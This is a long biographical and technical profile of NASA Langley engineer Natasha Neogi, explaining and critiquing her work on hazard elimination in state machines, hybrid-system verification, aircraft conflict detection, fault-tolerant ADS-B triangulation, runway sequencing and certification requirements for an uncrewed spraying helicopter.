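# Natasha Neogi: From Aerospace Academia to Assured Autonomy Research at NASA Langley

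## Her career in outline and her doctoral work at MIT, to 2002

Natasha A. Neogi is an aerospace engineer at NASA's Langley Research Center in Hampton, Virginia. She works on how to show that software, autonomous aircraft and machine-learning components (whose behavior comes from data instead of explicit programming) are safe enough to fly. She finished a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2002 and held a professorship at the University of Illinois before moving to NASA. *Natasha Neogi*, a speaker profile from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), lists her in 2021 as a senior researcher at Langley and a subproject manager in NASA's System-Wide Safety project, with an earlier post in the Office of the Chief Scientist at NASA Headquarters. AIAA's *Myths Busted! AI Systems Are Not Inherently Unsafe* (2025) describes a session on certifying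 artificial intelligence in which she was one of four panelists. Neogi (2026), an August talk, still gives Langley as her affiliation.

### The vocabulary of the field

A safety-critical system, such as an aircraft's landing gear, is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to an accident, such as two aircraft flying too close together. In her doctoral thesis, *Hazard Elimination Using Backwards Reachability Techniques in Discrete and Hybrid Models* (2002), Neogi grants that this definition is "somewhat arbitrary", because what counts as a hazard depends on where the engineer draws the boundary of the system.

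A state machine is a model that lists the states a system can be in and the inputs that move it from one to another. An autopilot behaves like one when it switches from "climb" to "hold altitude" at the selected height. But the aircraft's height and speed change smoothly, and engineers call a system that combines smooth changes with jumps between states a hybrid system.

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that a design or program has a stated property, for instance that an autopilot can never be in its climb and descent modes at once. Assurance is confidence, justified by argument and evidence, that a system meets its requirements. For a flight-control computer, both proofs and test records contribute to it. Certification is a regulator's formal finding that an aircraft or part meets the applicable safety rules. A new airliner design, for example, must be certified before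 it can carry passengers.

### Training and the problem she took on

Neogi trained in physics before moving into aviation safety. She earned an M.Phil. in theoretical physics at Cambridge in 1997 and then a Ph.D. in aeronautics and astronautics at MIT. The title page of her thesis is dated December 2001, and MIT awarded the degree in February 2002.

Her supervisor, Nancy Leveson, introduced her to software safety, and the thesis uses the definitions of safety and hazard from Leveson's 1995 book *Safeware*. Nancy Lynch, a computer scientist on the committee, worked with her to state the algorithm precisely and prove things about it. Lynch had also helped devise the mathematical model of hybrid systems that Neogi uses. The other two members, Eric Feron and Munther Dahleh, were control theorists. Feron advised her when the work hit obstacles, and Dahleh discussed reachability and controllability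 with her, which concern the states a system can get to and the inputs that will take it there.

The thesis starts from the weakness of testing. Some safety-critical systems must not fail more than once in a billion hours, and Neogi estimates that demonstrating such a rate would take at least 115,000 years of testing. Tests also miss problems that nobody thought to check for. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed in December 1999, most probably because its legs produced a false touchdown signal as they unfolded and the software shut down the engines. A systems test could have exposed the fault, but the touchdown sensors were wired incorrectly, and the team did not repeat the test with the wiring corrected.

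One alternative is to generate every state that a system can reach from its start and look for hazards among them. Real software usually has far too many states for this, a problem known as state explosion. Even a plain sequence of 20 if-statements can produce 2^20 execution paths, about a million.

### The Hazard Automaton Reduction Algorithm

Neogi's approach starts at the hazard and works back only to the last point at which the system could still have taken another path. Working back from a chosen state to find the states that lead to it is called backwards reachability. The idea of stopping early came from Leveson and Stolzy's *Safety Analysis Using Petri Nets* (1985), which developed it for Petri nets, a diagram notation used to model concurrent events. Neogi adapted it for state machines as the Hazard Automaton Reduction Algorithm (HARA).

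Its input is a hazard automaton, a state machine with risk labels, written

A = (Q, q₀, Q_L, Q_H, Z, Σ, δ).

Here Q is the set of states, q₀ the start state, Σ the set of inputs and δ the transition function, which gives the next state for each state and input. An engineer divides Q in advance into low-risk states Q_L and high-risk states Q_H. The hazards form a set Z inside Q_H. The start state must be low-risk, and every low-risk state must have at least one input that leads to a low-risk state.

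The search is for critical states. A critical state is a low-risk state from which the system can move to another low-risk state but can also move onto a path to the hazard. The algorithm finds them as follows:

1. Put the hazard on a list of states to process.
2. Take a state from the list and find its predecessors, the states with a transition into it.
3. If a predecessor is low-risk, it is critical, since the labeling rule guarantees it a low-risk way out. Delete its transition into the listed state.
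4. If a predecessor is high-risk, treat it as if it were a hazard too and add it to the list, unless the search has already dealt with it.
5. Continue until the list is empty, and return the automaton with the same states and inputs but fewer transitions.

Neogi proves two theorems about the result. The first is that the hazard is now unreachable. Any path from the start to the hazard begins in a low-risk state and ends in a high-risk one, so it must include a transition from low to high risk, and the algorithm has removed the last such transition on every path. The second, which she calls optimality, is that every path made up entirely of low-risk states remains, because the algorithm deletes only transitions from low-risk to high-risk states.

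"Optimality" is too strong a word for this, because the algorithm can exclude a useful maneuver that passes briefly through a high-risk state, and its result depends entirely on labels that somebody assigned by judgment. The algorithm may also remove a hazard that the system could never have reached. Neogi reasonably accepts this to avoid searching all the way back to the start.

Deleting a transition also leaves an input with no response. This breaks another rule from Leveson in Neogi's first chapter, that robust software must have a defined response to every possible input in every state. The algorithm therefore finds where the design has to change, but the engineer still has to decide what the system should do there instead.

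### Turning the search into matrix multiplication

To find predecessors quickly, Neogi borrows from control theory. Control engineers describe a system at step k by a column of numbers x(k) and update it with the equation

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k),

where u(k) is the input and A and B are fixed matrices (this A is a different object from the automaton above). Neogi turns a state machine into this form by giving each state its own entry in x. A nonzero entry means that the machine can be in that state. She reaches the construction by way of Markov chains, in which a matrix holds the probability of each one-step move, though for reachability it matters only whether an entry is zero.

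The following four-state example is an illustration made for this text and does not come from the thesis. Two aircraft can be on separate routes (state 1), converging with time to turn (state 2), converging too late for a normal turn (state 3), or closer than the required separation (state 4). States 1 and 2 are low-risk, state 3 is high-risk and state 4 is the hazard. From state 1 the aircraft stay apart or begin to converge. From state 2 they return to state 1 if a controller turns one of them, and otherwise enter state 3. State 3 leads to state 4, and after passing each other the aircraft go back to state 1. In the matrix A, a 1 marks a possible move from the column's state to the row's state:

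| | from 1 | from 2 | from 3 | from 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| to 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| to 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| to 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying by A moves one step forward, and multiplying by its transpose (A with its rows and columns swapped) moves one step back. The hazard is the column (0, 0, 0, 1). One step back gives (0, 0, 1, 0), which is state 3. That state is high-risk, so the search continues, and a second step back gives (0, 1, 0, 0), which is state 2. State 2 is low-risk. One step forward from it gives (1, 0, 1, 0), so it can lead to state 1 as well as state 3, and it is therefore critical.

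HARA deletes the move from 2 to 3 by changing the 1 in row 3 to a 0. Row 3 is then all zeros, so no state leads to state 3. Starting from (1, 0, 0, 0), repeated multiplication by the new matrix gives nonzero entries only for states 1 and 2. The harmless path from 1 to 2 and back remains. In practice, the designer would have to specify what happens instead of the deleted move, perhaps an automatic turn when the controller does nothing.

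For a machine with n states, n multiplications are always enough. Neogi takes this bound from the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, which shows that the nth and all higher powers of an n-by-n matrix are combinations of the lower ones. For a state machine, the bound follows more directly from the fact that a path that never repeats a state has at most n − 1 steps.

The main difficulty is the size of n. Neogi addresses this with abstraction, which she demonstrates on the gambler's ruin, a game in which a player and a bank bet a dollar at a time on coin flips until one of them is broke. With $200 in play, the game has 201 states, but she reduces it to an equation with a two-by-two matrix. This neat reduction works because every round follows the same rule, but aircraft software is rarely so regular.

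### The altitude switch

Her first demonstration uses a switch that reads one analog and two digital altimeters and powers up a device when an aircraft descends below 2,000 feet above the ground. Neogi assumed the device was safety-critical, such as landing gear, and modeled the switch in SpecTRM-RL, a specification language that represents each transition as a table of true-or-false conditions.

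She analyzed the hazard in which the aircraft is below the threshold and the device is off, while the switch is otherwise operating normally. In the critical state she found, the aircraft is at or above the threshold and the device is off. Her remedy is a rule that when the altitude reading drops below the threshold, either the device must turn on or the switch must enter its fault mode, which lights a warning lamp in the cockpit.

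This requirement is sensible, but it cannot be met if read strictly. The switch sends its power-on command only after it detects the aircraft crossing the threshold, and the specification allows the device two seconds to respond before a fault is declared. Until it responds, the aircraft is below 2,000 feet with the device off, however good the logic is. A workable version of the hazard would need a time limit.

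The example also shows that state explosion moves into the creation of the matrix. Neogi's matrix for the switch has 22 rows and 22 columns, one for each value that one of the variables can take. Four device statuses, four altitude values, three values for each of three altimeters and four control modes make 1,728 combinations. The hazard is a combination of low altitude and a device that is off, and a list of individually possible values does not record which of them occur together. Neogi recognizes that the components are "highly coupled" and that she has to build the matrix for all of them at once. But if every combination gets its own entry, the matrix has 1,728 rows and 1,728 columns, and each new variable multiplies that figure. She writes that all of the work goes into creating the matrix.

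### Medium-term conflict detection

The second demonstration is hybrid. Medium Term Conflict Detection (MTCD) was a tool that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, was developing to warn controllers of future conflicts. Leveson's students shared it as a test case. De Villepin (2001) used it in *A safety-centered approach to developing new air traffic management tools* to work out how to specify such tools safely.

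MTCD predicts each aircraft's path, surrounds it with a buffer for uncertainty and checks whether buffers overlap. It checks for conflicts between aircraft up to 20 minutes ahead and for flights into restricted airspace up to 60 minutes ahead. With 200 flights there are 19,900 pairs to compare, so the tool first filters out pairs that cannot conflict.

Neogi modeled each aircraft as a rigid body with twelve independent differential equations, then simplified these to linear ones that hold for small departures from steady flight. To apply HARA, she added a variable called Risk, with the values Low, High and Hazard. Whenever Risk changes during smooth motion, the model takes a dummy transition, so that every hazard begins with a discrete step. She proved that these dummy transitions add no new outward behavior to the model.

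The hazard she chose was a missed detection, in which an aircraft's buffer overlaps that of a restricted airspace but MTCD has not reported a conflict. The critical state is the last point at which a controller's command could still keep the aircraft out. Neogi suggests warning the controller whenever an aircraft's path is about to become inflexible and giving advice on routing other aircraft. She admits that many of these warnings would be unnecessary. Her chapter gives no distance or lead time for the critical point. It is best read as a worked procedure, since it measures nothing about Eurocontrol's tool.

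A more serious gap is that the theorem behind her calculation puts no limit on the size of the control input, which makes the set of reachable states the same however little time is available. Real ailerons and elevators can move only so far, and those limits determine when it is too late to turn, so the theorem alone is not enough to find the last safe moment. Overestimating the available control would be dangerous because it would place that moment too late.

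### Does the method avoid the termination problem?

The main alternative to Neogi's approach was model checking, in which a program explores the states of a model and returns a counterexample if it finds a violation. Neogi (2002) writes in her abstract that model checking is unsatisfactory for conflict detection because a backwards search may never terminate, and that her approach "does not encounter this problem."

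This problem does not arise for finite state machines, because a model checker working on a finite model must eventually run out of new states. It may exhaust the computer's memory or take too long before then, but those limits come from the model's size, and the matrix method has them too.

The claim is too strong for hybrid systems. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1995) proved in *What's decidable about hybrid automata?* that reachability is undecidable even for timed automata with a single stopwatch. Timed automata are state machines with clocks that all run at the same rate, and a stopwatch is a clock that can pause. "Undecidable" means no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. Sayan Mitra of the University of Illinois concludes in his course slides, *Reachability analysis*, that automatic verification of safety properties is impossible for a related class of hybrid systems.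 It may still be possible to analyze particular systems, but rewriting them as matrices cannot produce a general guarantee.

Neogi's matrices handle the smooth motion within one mode of flight. When the search reaches the edge of that mode without finding a critical state, she takes the available discrete transitions, computes new matrices and begins again. The procedure's guarantee fails here because nothing limits the number of rounds.

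A narrower but useful point still holds. HARA can stop early when a critical region lies near the hazard, because it does not need to find out whether the hazard is reachable from the start. This happened with MTCD, and in chapter 8 Neogi attributes the absence of termination problems to the "close proximity" of the critical and hazardous regions. A model checker told to stop at the critical region would presumably have stopped early too.

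Chapter 8 is more careful than the abstract in other ways. Neogi guarantees a result only for purely discrete designs, where a finite number of multiplications either finds a critical state or shows that the whole design is hazardous. For hybrid systems, she acknowledges that a critical state may lie in a region the search has not yet explored, and she suggests reconsidering the design if the search finds none. She also concedes that adding aircraft to the MTCD model increases the coupling between its variables until the computation outweighs the algorithm's benefit, and she leaves controlling that complexity to future work.

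## Air traffic research at the University of Illinois and the move to NASA, 2002 to 2014

### The Illinois post

After MIT, Neogi became an assistant professor of aerospace engineering at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. Her exact start date is unclear. The earliest firm evidence is from 2004, when *Utilizing the Structure of Safety Properties to Aid in the Verification of Hybrid Controllers*, her paper for that summer's American Control Conference, listed her address in the university's Talbot Laboratory. *The Next-Generation Air Transportation System*, a program on the local public radio station WILL, names her as an assistant professor. The program's web address dates it to December 2007. She still had that title in June 2009.

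NASA's Ames Research Center helped pay for the 2004 paper through its Design for Safety program, and the National Science Foundation and Boeing later funded her work on aircraft positioning. Daniel Uhlig, a research assistant at the university's Coordinated Science Laboratory, worked with her on that project. She also supervised Asal Naseri's doctoral dissertation, *Mode identification using stochastic hybrid models with applications to conflict detection and resolution*, for which Naseri received her doctorate in May 2010. Neogi's dblp bibliography lists papers from these years on simulating biological systems (2004), on controllers that tolerate failures (2007, with Shengxiang Jiang and Petros Voulgaris) and on multi-player games (2008, with Cédric Langbort).

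### Reducing infinitely many states to a few

The 2004 paper is again about MTCD, the conflict detection tool from her thesis. A hybrid model of aircraft has infinitely many states, because altitude, speed and pitch can take any value in a range, so no program can check them one by one. Predicate abstraction avoids this by grouping states according to which conditions they satisfy from a fixed list, called predicates. One predicate might be that two aircraft are within 1,000 feet of each other vertically. With k predicates, each discrete mode of the system has at most 2^k groups of states, however many continuous variables there are. Neogi credits the technique to a 2002 paper by Rajeev Alur and colleagues.

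The simplified model has a transition from one group to another if any state in the first can move to any state in the second. It therefore includes every move that the real system can make, and if no reachable group contains a hazard, the real system is safe. But the model can raise false alarms, because if one state leads into a group and a different state leads out of it, the model contains a path that no aircraft could fly.

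Neogi's own contribution is the choice of predicates. She takes them from the safety property itself, adds any needed to cover every case, and removes those that follow logically from the rest. This saves computation because a program needs to compare exact values only for variables that could change whether a predicate is true. If an aircraft's group depends on altitude alone, its pitch matters only through its effect on altitude, so an approximate value for pitch is enough.

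She also proposes an order for the predicates, starting with the one that depends on the fewest variables and continuing with whichever shares the most variables with it. She joins each new predicate to the earlier ones with "or", so the earlier predicates imply the later ones, but she writes that a later predicate implies all the earlier ones. The error doesn't affect her aircraft example, which is too small to need the ordering.

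### The missed conflict

The example concerns vertical separation. In the paper, aircraft below 2,900 feet must stay more than 1,000 feet apart, and above that altitude the minimum rises to 2,000 feet. (The figure is probably a slip for flight level 290, or 29,000 feet, where the standard traditionally changed, but the logic is the same.) The original specification had two conflict rules:

- both aircraft are above 2,900 feet and no more than 2,000 feet apart;
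- both aircraft are below 2,900 feet and no more than 1,000 feet apart.

Neither rule applies when one aircraft is above the line and the other below it. Neogi adds a 2,000-foot rule for each of these mixed cases and then simplifies the four rules to two. If the altitudes are z₁ and z₂, the aircraft are in conflict when

|z₁ − z₂| ≤ 1000, or
|z₁ − z₂| ≤ 2000 and (z₁ > 2900 or z₂ > 2900).

Two yes-or-no answers make four groups, so each group has only three others to move to. To find which moves are possible, Neogi models six variables: forward and vertical speed, pitch, pitch rate, elevator angle and thrust. She encloses their possible values in ellipsoids, a method developed by Kurzhanski and Varaiya, and integrates only the vertical speed explicitly. The ellipsoids are somewhat larger than the true range of values, which can cause false alarms but not missed hazards.

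The search finds a case with one aircraft at 2,800 feet and another at 1,300, which is enough separation. The upper aircraft then climbs to 3,000 feet. This widens the gap from 1,500 to 1,700 feet, but the aircraft are now in conflict because the minimum separation is now 2,000 feet. The corrected rules detect this conflict, which both of the original rules miss.

This was a real gap in the specification, but the demanding part of the method did little to find it. Each aircraft can be above or below the line, which gives four combinations, and the original rules cover two. Listing the combinations would have revealed the gap, and knowing that an aircraft can climb through 2,900 feet doesn't require flight dynamics.

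The ellipsoid method improves on the thesis mainly by assuming a hard limit on control inputs, so what an aircraft can reach now depends on the time available. The 2004 search also runs forward through a finite set of groups, whereas the doctoral algorithm worked backward from the hazard.

Neogi expects the method to scale well when a problem's symmetries and dynamics allow a few groups, each with few successors and few variables to track. She gives no running times, and her example has one pair of aircraft moving in a vertical plane. Ten aircraft would make 45 pairs, and two predicates for each pair would allow up to 2^90 combinations of true and false values. Many of those would be impossible, but the coupling between aircraft that limited her thesis remains a problem.

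### Detecting a change of flight mode

Predicting a conflict also requires knowing what each aircraft is doing. A controller who separates two aircraft by altitude needs to know if one has started to climb, but a flight track is only a series of imprecise positions. In *Using Hidden Markov Models to Detect Mode Changes in Aircraft Flight Data*, Neogi and Naseri (2006) set out to infer the mode (climb, descent or level flight) from the track.

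A hidden Markov model includes the probability of switching between modes from one reading to the next and the probability of each possible reading in each mode. Neogi and Naseri used learning techniques to tune such a model, then evaluated real flight tracks against it.

Some invented numbers show how the inference works. Suppose that an aircraft starts in level flight and has a 10% chance of beginning a climb before each reading, and the same chance of leveling off again once it is climbing. Suppose too that 80% of readings show a rise during a climb, and 10% do in level flight because of noise. After one rising reading, the probability of a climb is

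(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 47%.

A second rising reading brings it to 88%. An alert after the first reading would be wrong about half the time, but waiting for the second leaves less time to act.

Naseri Kouzehgarani (the name on the 2010 thesis) treated this trade-off between timely warnings and false alarms as central to the problem. The thesis extends the model to turning flight and to many aircraft, and proves that aircraft can safely avoid one another by following a shared rule, without a central controller. The basic technique has held up well. In *Hidden Markov Models and Flight Phase Identification*, Perrichon, Gendre and Klein used it to identify six phases of flight, from taxi to rollout, with a median accuracy of about 97%. However, dividing a whole flight into phases is easier than recognizing a climb in its first seconds.

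### Finding a position from unreliable beacons

In 2009 Neogi turned to the problem that some aircraft data may be wrong or deliberately false. Under Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B), an aircraft transmits its position, velocity and the time about once a second. In *Distributed Triangulation in the Presence Faulty and Byzantine Beacons in Aircraft Networks*, Uhlig, Kiyavash and Neogi proposed that a small aircraft could use these broadcasts as navigation beacons. The travel time of a message gives the distance to its sender, which in two dimensions places the receiver on a circle around that sender. Three such circles fix the receiver's position.

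A faulty beacon gives a circle that misses the true position. A harder case is a group of beacons that all point to the same false position because of an attack or a shared software bug. Uhlig and colleagues call these beacons Byzantine and tested two algorithms that could handle both problems.

Random Selection draws three beacons, calculates a position and counts how many other beacons agree with it within a set tolerance. If enough do, it recalculates the position from all those that agree. If not, it draws another three. Intelligent Redraw adds one beacon at a time and finds where that beacon's circle crosses those of the earlier beacons. Each pair of circles gives two candidate positions, and the algorithm checks both against the other beacons. It skips any beacon that agrees with a candidate it has already tried.

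Working with pairs helps when faults are common. If 80% of the beacons are faulty, three chosen at random are all correct only about once in 125 draws (0.2³), while a pair is correct about once in 25. In simulations with 30, 50 and 100 beacons, Intelligent Redraw was faster than Random Selection once random faults exceeded 23%, 30% and 50% respectively. Random Selection was always faster against colluding beacons, which generate many plausible false positions for Intelligent Redraw to check.

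When faults were independent, the algorithms could find the right position even if 80% of beacons were wrong, because random errors rarely agree. When beacons collude, the correct ones have to outnumber them. In *Fault tolerant triangulation in distributed aircraft networks with Automatic Dependent Surveillance Broadcast*, Uhlig, Kiyavash and Neogi (2010) derived a ratio that approaches one correct aircraft for each colluding one. The classic Byzantine generals problem requires more than two-thirds of the participants to be honest, but those honest participants must also agree with each other while traitors send them different messages. A navigating aircraft only has to find its own position, and every receiver in range hears the same broadcast.

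The simulations favor the scheme because they supply the distances directly. A real receiver would have to measure travel times, and a clock error of one-millionth of a second changes a distance by 300 meters. The senders also get their positions from GPS, so an outage that affected them too would leave the small aircraft with no positions to work from. The worry about false broadcasts was well founded. ADS-B has since become a regulatory standard around the world, but its messages are neither encrypted nor authenticated, according to *Scaling the Timing-Based Detection of Anomalies in Real-World Aircraft Trajectories*.

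### Sequencing landings

The number of aircraft a runway can handle depends partly on their order, because a small aircraft needs time to stay clear of the turbulence behind a heavy one. In the figures Neogi's group used, a small aircraft must land at least 196 seconds after a heavy one, but a heavy aircraft can follow a small one after 60 seconds. Two small aircraft need 82 seconds between them, and two heavy ones need 96. If two of each are ready to land, the order heavy, small, heavy, small takes 452 seconds from first landing to last, while the order small, small, heavy, heavy takes 238 seconds.

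Finding the best order is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time (time limited by a fixed power of the number of aircraft). Harikiopoulo and Neogi (2011), in *Polynomial-Time Feasibility Condition for Multiclass Aircraft Sequencing on a Single-Runway Airport*, made the problem manageable by using the Federal Aviation Administration's weight classes. Aircraft in the same class have the same separation requirements, so within a class they may as well land in order of arrival. The only remaining choice at each step is which class lands next, and that depends only on which class landed last and how many aircraft remain in each. With ten aircraft in each of three classes, there are 3 × 11³ = 3,993 such combinations, compared with about 2.7 × 10³² possible orders of 30 aircraft.

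The algorithm tests whether every aircraft can land by a deadline D, working backward from D. If the aircraft still waiting need at least t seconds, the current one must land by D − t, and the sequence fails if it cannot. The initial deadline comes from first-come, first-served order. The algorithm then tightens it by repeatedly halving the interval that contains the best deadline, and finishes with steps of one unit. In 1980, Harilaos Psaraftis had solved the version in which all aircraft are ready at the start, so the advance was to allow different arrival times.

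Harikiopoulo and Neogi conclude too broadly that the scheduling problem is not NP-complete (NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions are easy to check). Their algorithm runs in polynomial time only if the number of weight classes is fixed, and the computation grows exponentially as that number rises. Fixing the number is reasonable for airports, where three classes may be enough.

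The remaining obstacle was the time needed to compute a landing sequence for several runways. In *Multi-Runway Aircraft Sequencing at Congested Airports*, Bojanowski, Harikiopoulo and Neogi simulated 30 aircraft landing on three runways. Depending on the mix of aircraft, the last landing came up to 21% later under first-come, first-served than under their algorithm. But the calculation took 557 seconds on a Pentium 4 computer, and 30 aircraft arrive in about 655 seconds at the simulated rate of 165 an hour. With five weight classes, the calculation took more than 20 hours, which was too slow for a controller who has to revise the sequence as traffic arrives. Airports that cannot build more runways still face this sequencing problem, and *Scheduling problem of aircrafts on a same runway and dual runways* (2025) addresses it for one and two runways.

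### The move to Hampton

Neogi probably moved from Illinois to the National Institute of Aerospace (NIA) in Hampton, Virginia, between May 2010, when Naseri graduated, and June 2011. The best evidence is the author note in the June 2011 multi-runway paper, which lists her at NIA. The single-runway article, published in March 2011, lists her at Illinois, but it was already in press in 2010.

NIA had close ties to NASA but was a separate employer. NASA describes it as a non-profit research and graduate institute created to support Langley's mission. According to Aerospace America, AIAA's magazine, it opened in 2002 under a cooperative agreement with Langley.

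It is unclear when she joined Langley itself. AIAA's 2021 profile lists her NASA posts without a starting date and omits both Illinois and NIA. AIAA's Hampton Roads section named her its Young Engineer of the Year for 2012, and she also won the Peninsula Engineers Council's Doug Ensor Award. These honors show that she was established in the area by then, but not whether she worked for Langley or neighboring NIA.

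### From models to code

In Hampton, Neogi began working with Heber Herencia-Zapana. At a conference in June 2012 they presented *Modular Methods for Verification and Validation of Air Traffic Control Algorithms*. In modular verification, engineers prove a property of each component separately and then show that these properties together guarantee the behavior of the whole system. In 2004, Neogi had listed this method among the remedies for state explosion. Its weakness is that engineers often have to make assumptions about other components when proving a property of one, and must then prove those assumptions too.

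Another project that year dealt with the gap between a control engineer's equations and the program that runs on the aircraft. In *Developing proof carrying code to formally assure termination* (2012), Romain Jobredeaux, Herencia-Zapana, Neogi and Eric Feron, who had been on Neogi's doctoral committee, used a simple altitude-hold system as their example. Its n processors must agree on a result even if some fail and the links between them change.

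They first proved that the processors reach agreement, using a function similar to a Lyapunov function, which control engineers use to show that a system settles down. In a simple averaging scheme, this function could be the gap between the highest and lowest values. The proof limits the time needed to reach agreement to an amount proportional to n³, where n is the number of processors, so doubling the number of processors multiplies the limit by eight.

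The next step was to write the facts behind this proof into the C program as formal annotations. A tool called Frama-C turns the annotations into statements to prove, and a theorem prover checks them. If every proof succeeds, the program will finish and return a valid result. This goes further than Neogi's earlier work, which verified models but did not establish whether the software matched them. But people still had to guide part of the translation, and a proof about C code does not rule out errors that a compiler introduces.

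Feron's group later automated more of the process. *From Design to Implementation* (Wang, Jobredeaux and colleagues, 2013) describes a tool that takes an engineer's design and generates control code, along with annotations that other tools can check. Herencia-Zapana was a co-author, but Neogi was not.

By 2014 she was also applying formal methods to spacecraft. dblp lists two papers from that year on small satellites, both with William Edmonson and Jules Chenou. One, also with Herencia-Zapana, proposes a design process that is both formal and agile, a software term for working in short cycles and revising often. The other, also with Albert Esterline, concerns consistency between the description of a whole satellite and the descriptions of its components. They would be inconsistent, for example, if each component met its own power limit but together they needed more than the solar panels could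 supply.

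## Requirements and evidence for uncrewed aircraft at NASA Langley, 2014 to 2022

### Rules that assume a pilot

By May 2015 Neogi was working at Langley itself and had turned to the rules aircraft must meet. In *The Role of Regulation in Access to Civilian Airspace*, Neogi, Maddalon and colleagues (2015) examined how regulation limits uncrewed aircraft systems (UAS). A UAS is an aircraft with no pilot on board, plus its ground equipment and communication links. One barrier they named was that nobody had made an adequate safety argument for using cheap off-the-shelf components in safety-critical roles.

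Airworthiness rules cover an aircraft's design, construction and maintenance. For piloted aircraft, their main purpose is to prevent the aircraft's destruction, which would probably kill the people inside. This also protects people on the ground. But a drone that crashes in an empty field may harm nobody. The helicopter rules also don't cover the radio link to a remote pilot, and other regulations rely on a pilot on board to see and avoid other aircraft.

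In August 2016, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began allowing drones under 55 pounds to fly commercially without airworthiness certification if they stayed low, within sight and away from uninvolved people. Large uncrewed aircraft sharing airspace with airliners would probably still have to meet most of the existing rules. Hayhurst, Maddalon and colleagues (2016) addressed the aircraft between these two groups in *Design Requirements for Unmanned Rotorcraft used in Low-Risk Concepts of Operation*.

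### The crop-spraying helicopter

Kelly Hayhurst, Jeffrey Maddalon and Neogi of Langley worked on this problem with Harry Verstynen of Whirlwind Engineering. Their test case was a remotely piloted helicopter that sprays small patches of crops. They and two co-authors published the full study in November 2015 as *Mock Certification Basis for an Unmanned Rotorcraft for Precision Agricultural Spraying*. A certification basis is the set of requirements a particular aircraft design must meet to be certified. Theirs was a mock because no manufacturer was applying for approval, and it had no standing as FAA policy.

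They began with a concept of operations, which described how and where the aircraft would fly. The helicopter would treat fields of up to 160 acres in thinly populated countryside, flying a few feet above the crop. It could work at night or in fog, but always within radio range of its pilot. It would operate inside one boundary and below 400 feet, and a containment boundary just outside the first marked the limit it must never cross. If the crew kept people out of the area and the helicopter stayed inside it, a crash would generally be an economic problem rather than a safety problem.

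The model for the aircraft was the DP-14, a two-rotor prototype from Dragonfly Pictures. It weighed about 1,000 pounds, could carry 430 pounds and could fly for 2.4 hours.

The next step was to decide which failures mattered. In *Expanding the Envelope of UAS Certification* (2016), Maddalon, Hayhurst and colleagues explain that they had to redefine "catastrophic" to cover any failure expected to kill someone, remove all safety margins or leave the crew completely unable to perform their safety role. Under this definition, a helicopter flying away out of control is catastrophic even if it hits nobody, but a crash inside the empty field is not.

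The team identified 15 hazards serious enough to need a design requirement. They then checked each of the 260 rules in Part 27, the US airworthiness standard for ordinary helicopters, to see whether it helped to control one of those hazards. They later repeated the exercise for the same helicopter carrying cargo:

| What happened to the Part 27 rules | Crop spraying | Cargo delivery |
|---|---|---|
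| Kept as written | 11 | 17 |
| Kept with small changes | 56 | 59 |
| Merged by intent into broader requirements | 74 | 80 |
| Excluded | 119 | 104 |

For crop spraying, the 74 merged rules became four broad requirements on control and stability, structural strength, and the engine and its supporting systems. The team also wrote four new requirements on staying within the boundary, avoiding other aircraft, avoiding obstacles and people on the ground, and the radio link. With the 67 rules kept individually, the total was 75 requirements.

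Most of the new or merged requirements specify a result and leave the method to the designer. For example, the radio link must work throughout the permitted airspace whatever the helicopter's attitude, but the manufacturer can choose the technology.

### From a broken rotor to a clutch

Rotor failure is an example of a hazard that led to a requirement. In an ordinary helicopter it endangers the people on board, but with the sprayer, a fast-moving piece of the rotor could leave the field and hit a crew member, a neighbor or a passing car.

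A wide buffer around the field would help, but the team judged it impractical on many farms, and a rough calculation supports them. Ignoring air resistance, a part that fell from 400 feet at the helicopter's top speed of 100 knots would travel about 840 feet before landing. That is almost a third of the width of a square 160-acre field, and a broken blade tip would start out much faster.

The team therefore looked for ways to prevent the failure. One cause is an engine seizing suddenly while still connected to the rotors. Part 27 already requires a device, usually a clutch, that automatically disconnects a failed engine. The team considered requiring only that the engine and rotor drive throw off no dangerous parts. A manufacturer would then have had to set its own requirements for gears, shafts and bearings, and would probably have fitted a clutch anyway. The team kept the Part 27 requirement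 with small changes.

Another cause is a rotor striking the ground, an obstacle or the aircraft itself. The old rules were less useful for preventing this. Under one of them, takeoff must not demand exceptional piloting skill, which is hard to apply to an autopilot. The team replaced such rules with a requirement for enough control margin to prevent rotor strikes.

The researchers did not see at first that they needed a requirement for flying debris, because a crash in an empty field seemed harmless. Rules meant to protect the aircraft had also protected bystanders from debris, and dropping those rules exposed the hazard. Anyone who removes a safety rule because its stated purpose no longer applies could make the same mistake.

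Containment needed a new requirement because a fault in the autopilot can also disable the geofence, the virtual boundary that the autopilot enforces on many drones. The team proposed a separate system that finds the helicopter's position from at least three ground transmitters and predicts when it will reach the boundary. If the helicopter does not change course in time, the system uses its own power supply to close an emergency fuel valve. The valve must close early enough for the helicopter to come down inside the outer line, so the designer has to find the last safe moment to close it, a type of problem Neogi also addressed in her thesis.

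### How far the study reaches

The cargo study tested whether the requirements would still suit the helicopter if it carried supplies through uninhabited corridors less than 60 miles long, such as between Nuiqsut and Deadhorse in Alaska. Only 17 requirements were new or changed, mostly because the aircraft would carry cargo and fly higher, faster and out of sight. (The study's summary lists 77 Part 27 rules kept and 103 excluded, while the main text lists 76 and 104.) The result is encouraging, but the test was mild because the team had again chosen a nearly empty place to fly.

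Hayhurst and colleagues list as a lesson that weight has little influence on the requirements for many kinds of operation, but comparing the two studies cannot show this because both used the same 1,000-pound helicopter. It is still reasonable to argue that weight matters less when an aircraft cannot reach anyone.

The paper acknowledges that it considered only remotely piloted aircraft on low-risk missions and did not decide how reliable each system had to be. For example, a requirement to detect people in the field is incomplete without a limit on how often the detector may fail. The paper also calls hazard assessment subjective and says that manufacturers would still need an agreed way to demonstrate compliance. *Safety and Certification Considerations for Expanding the Use of UAS* (Hayhurst, Maddalon and colleagues, 2016) adds that the economic benefit to farmers was an assumption and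 that the reliability of hobby-grade components was largely unknown.

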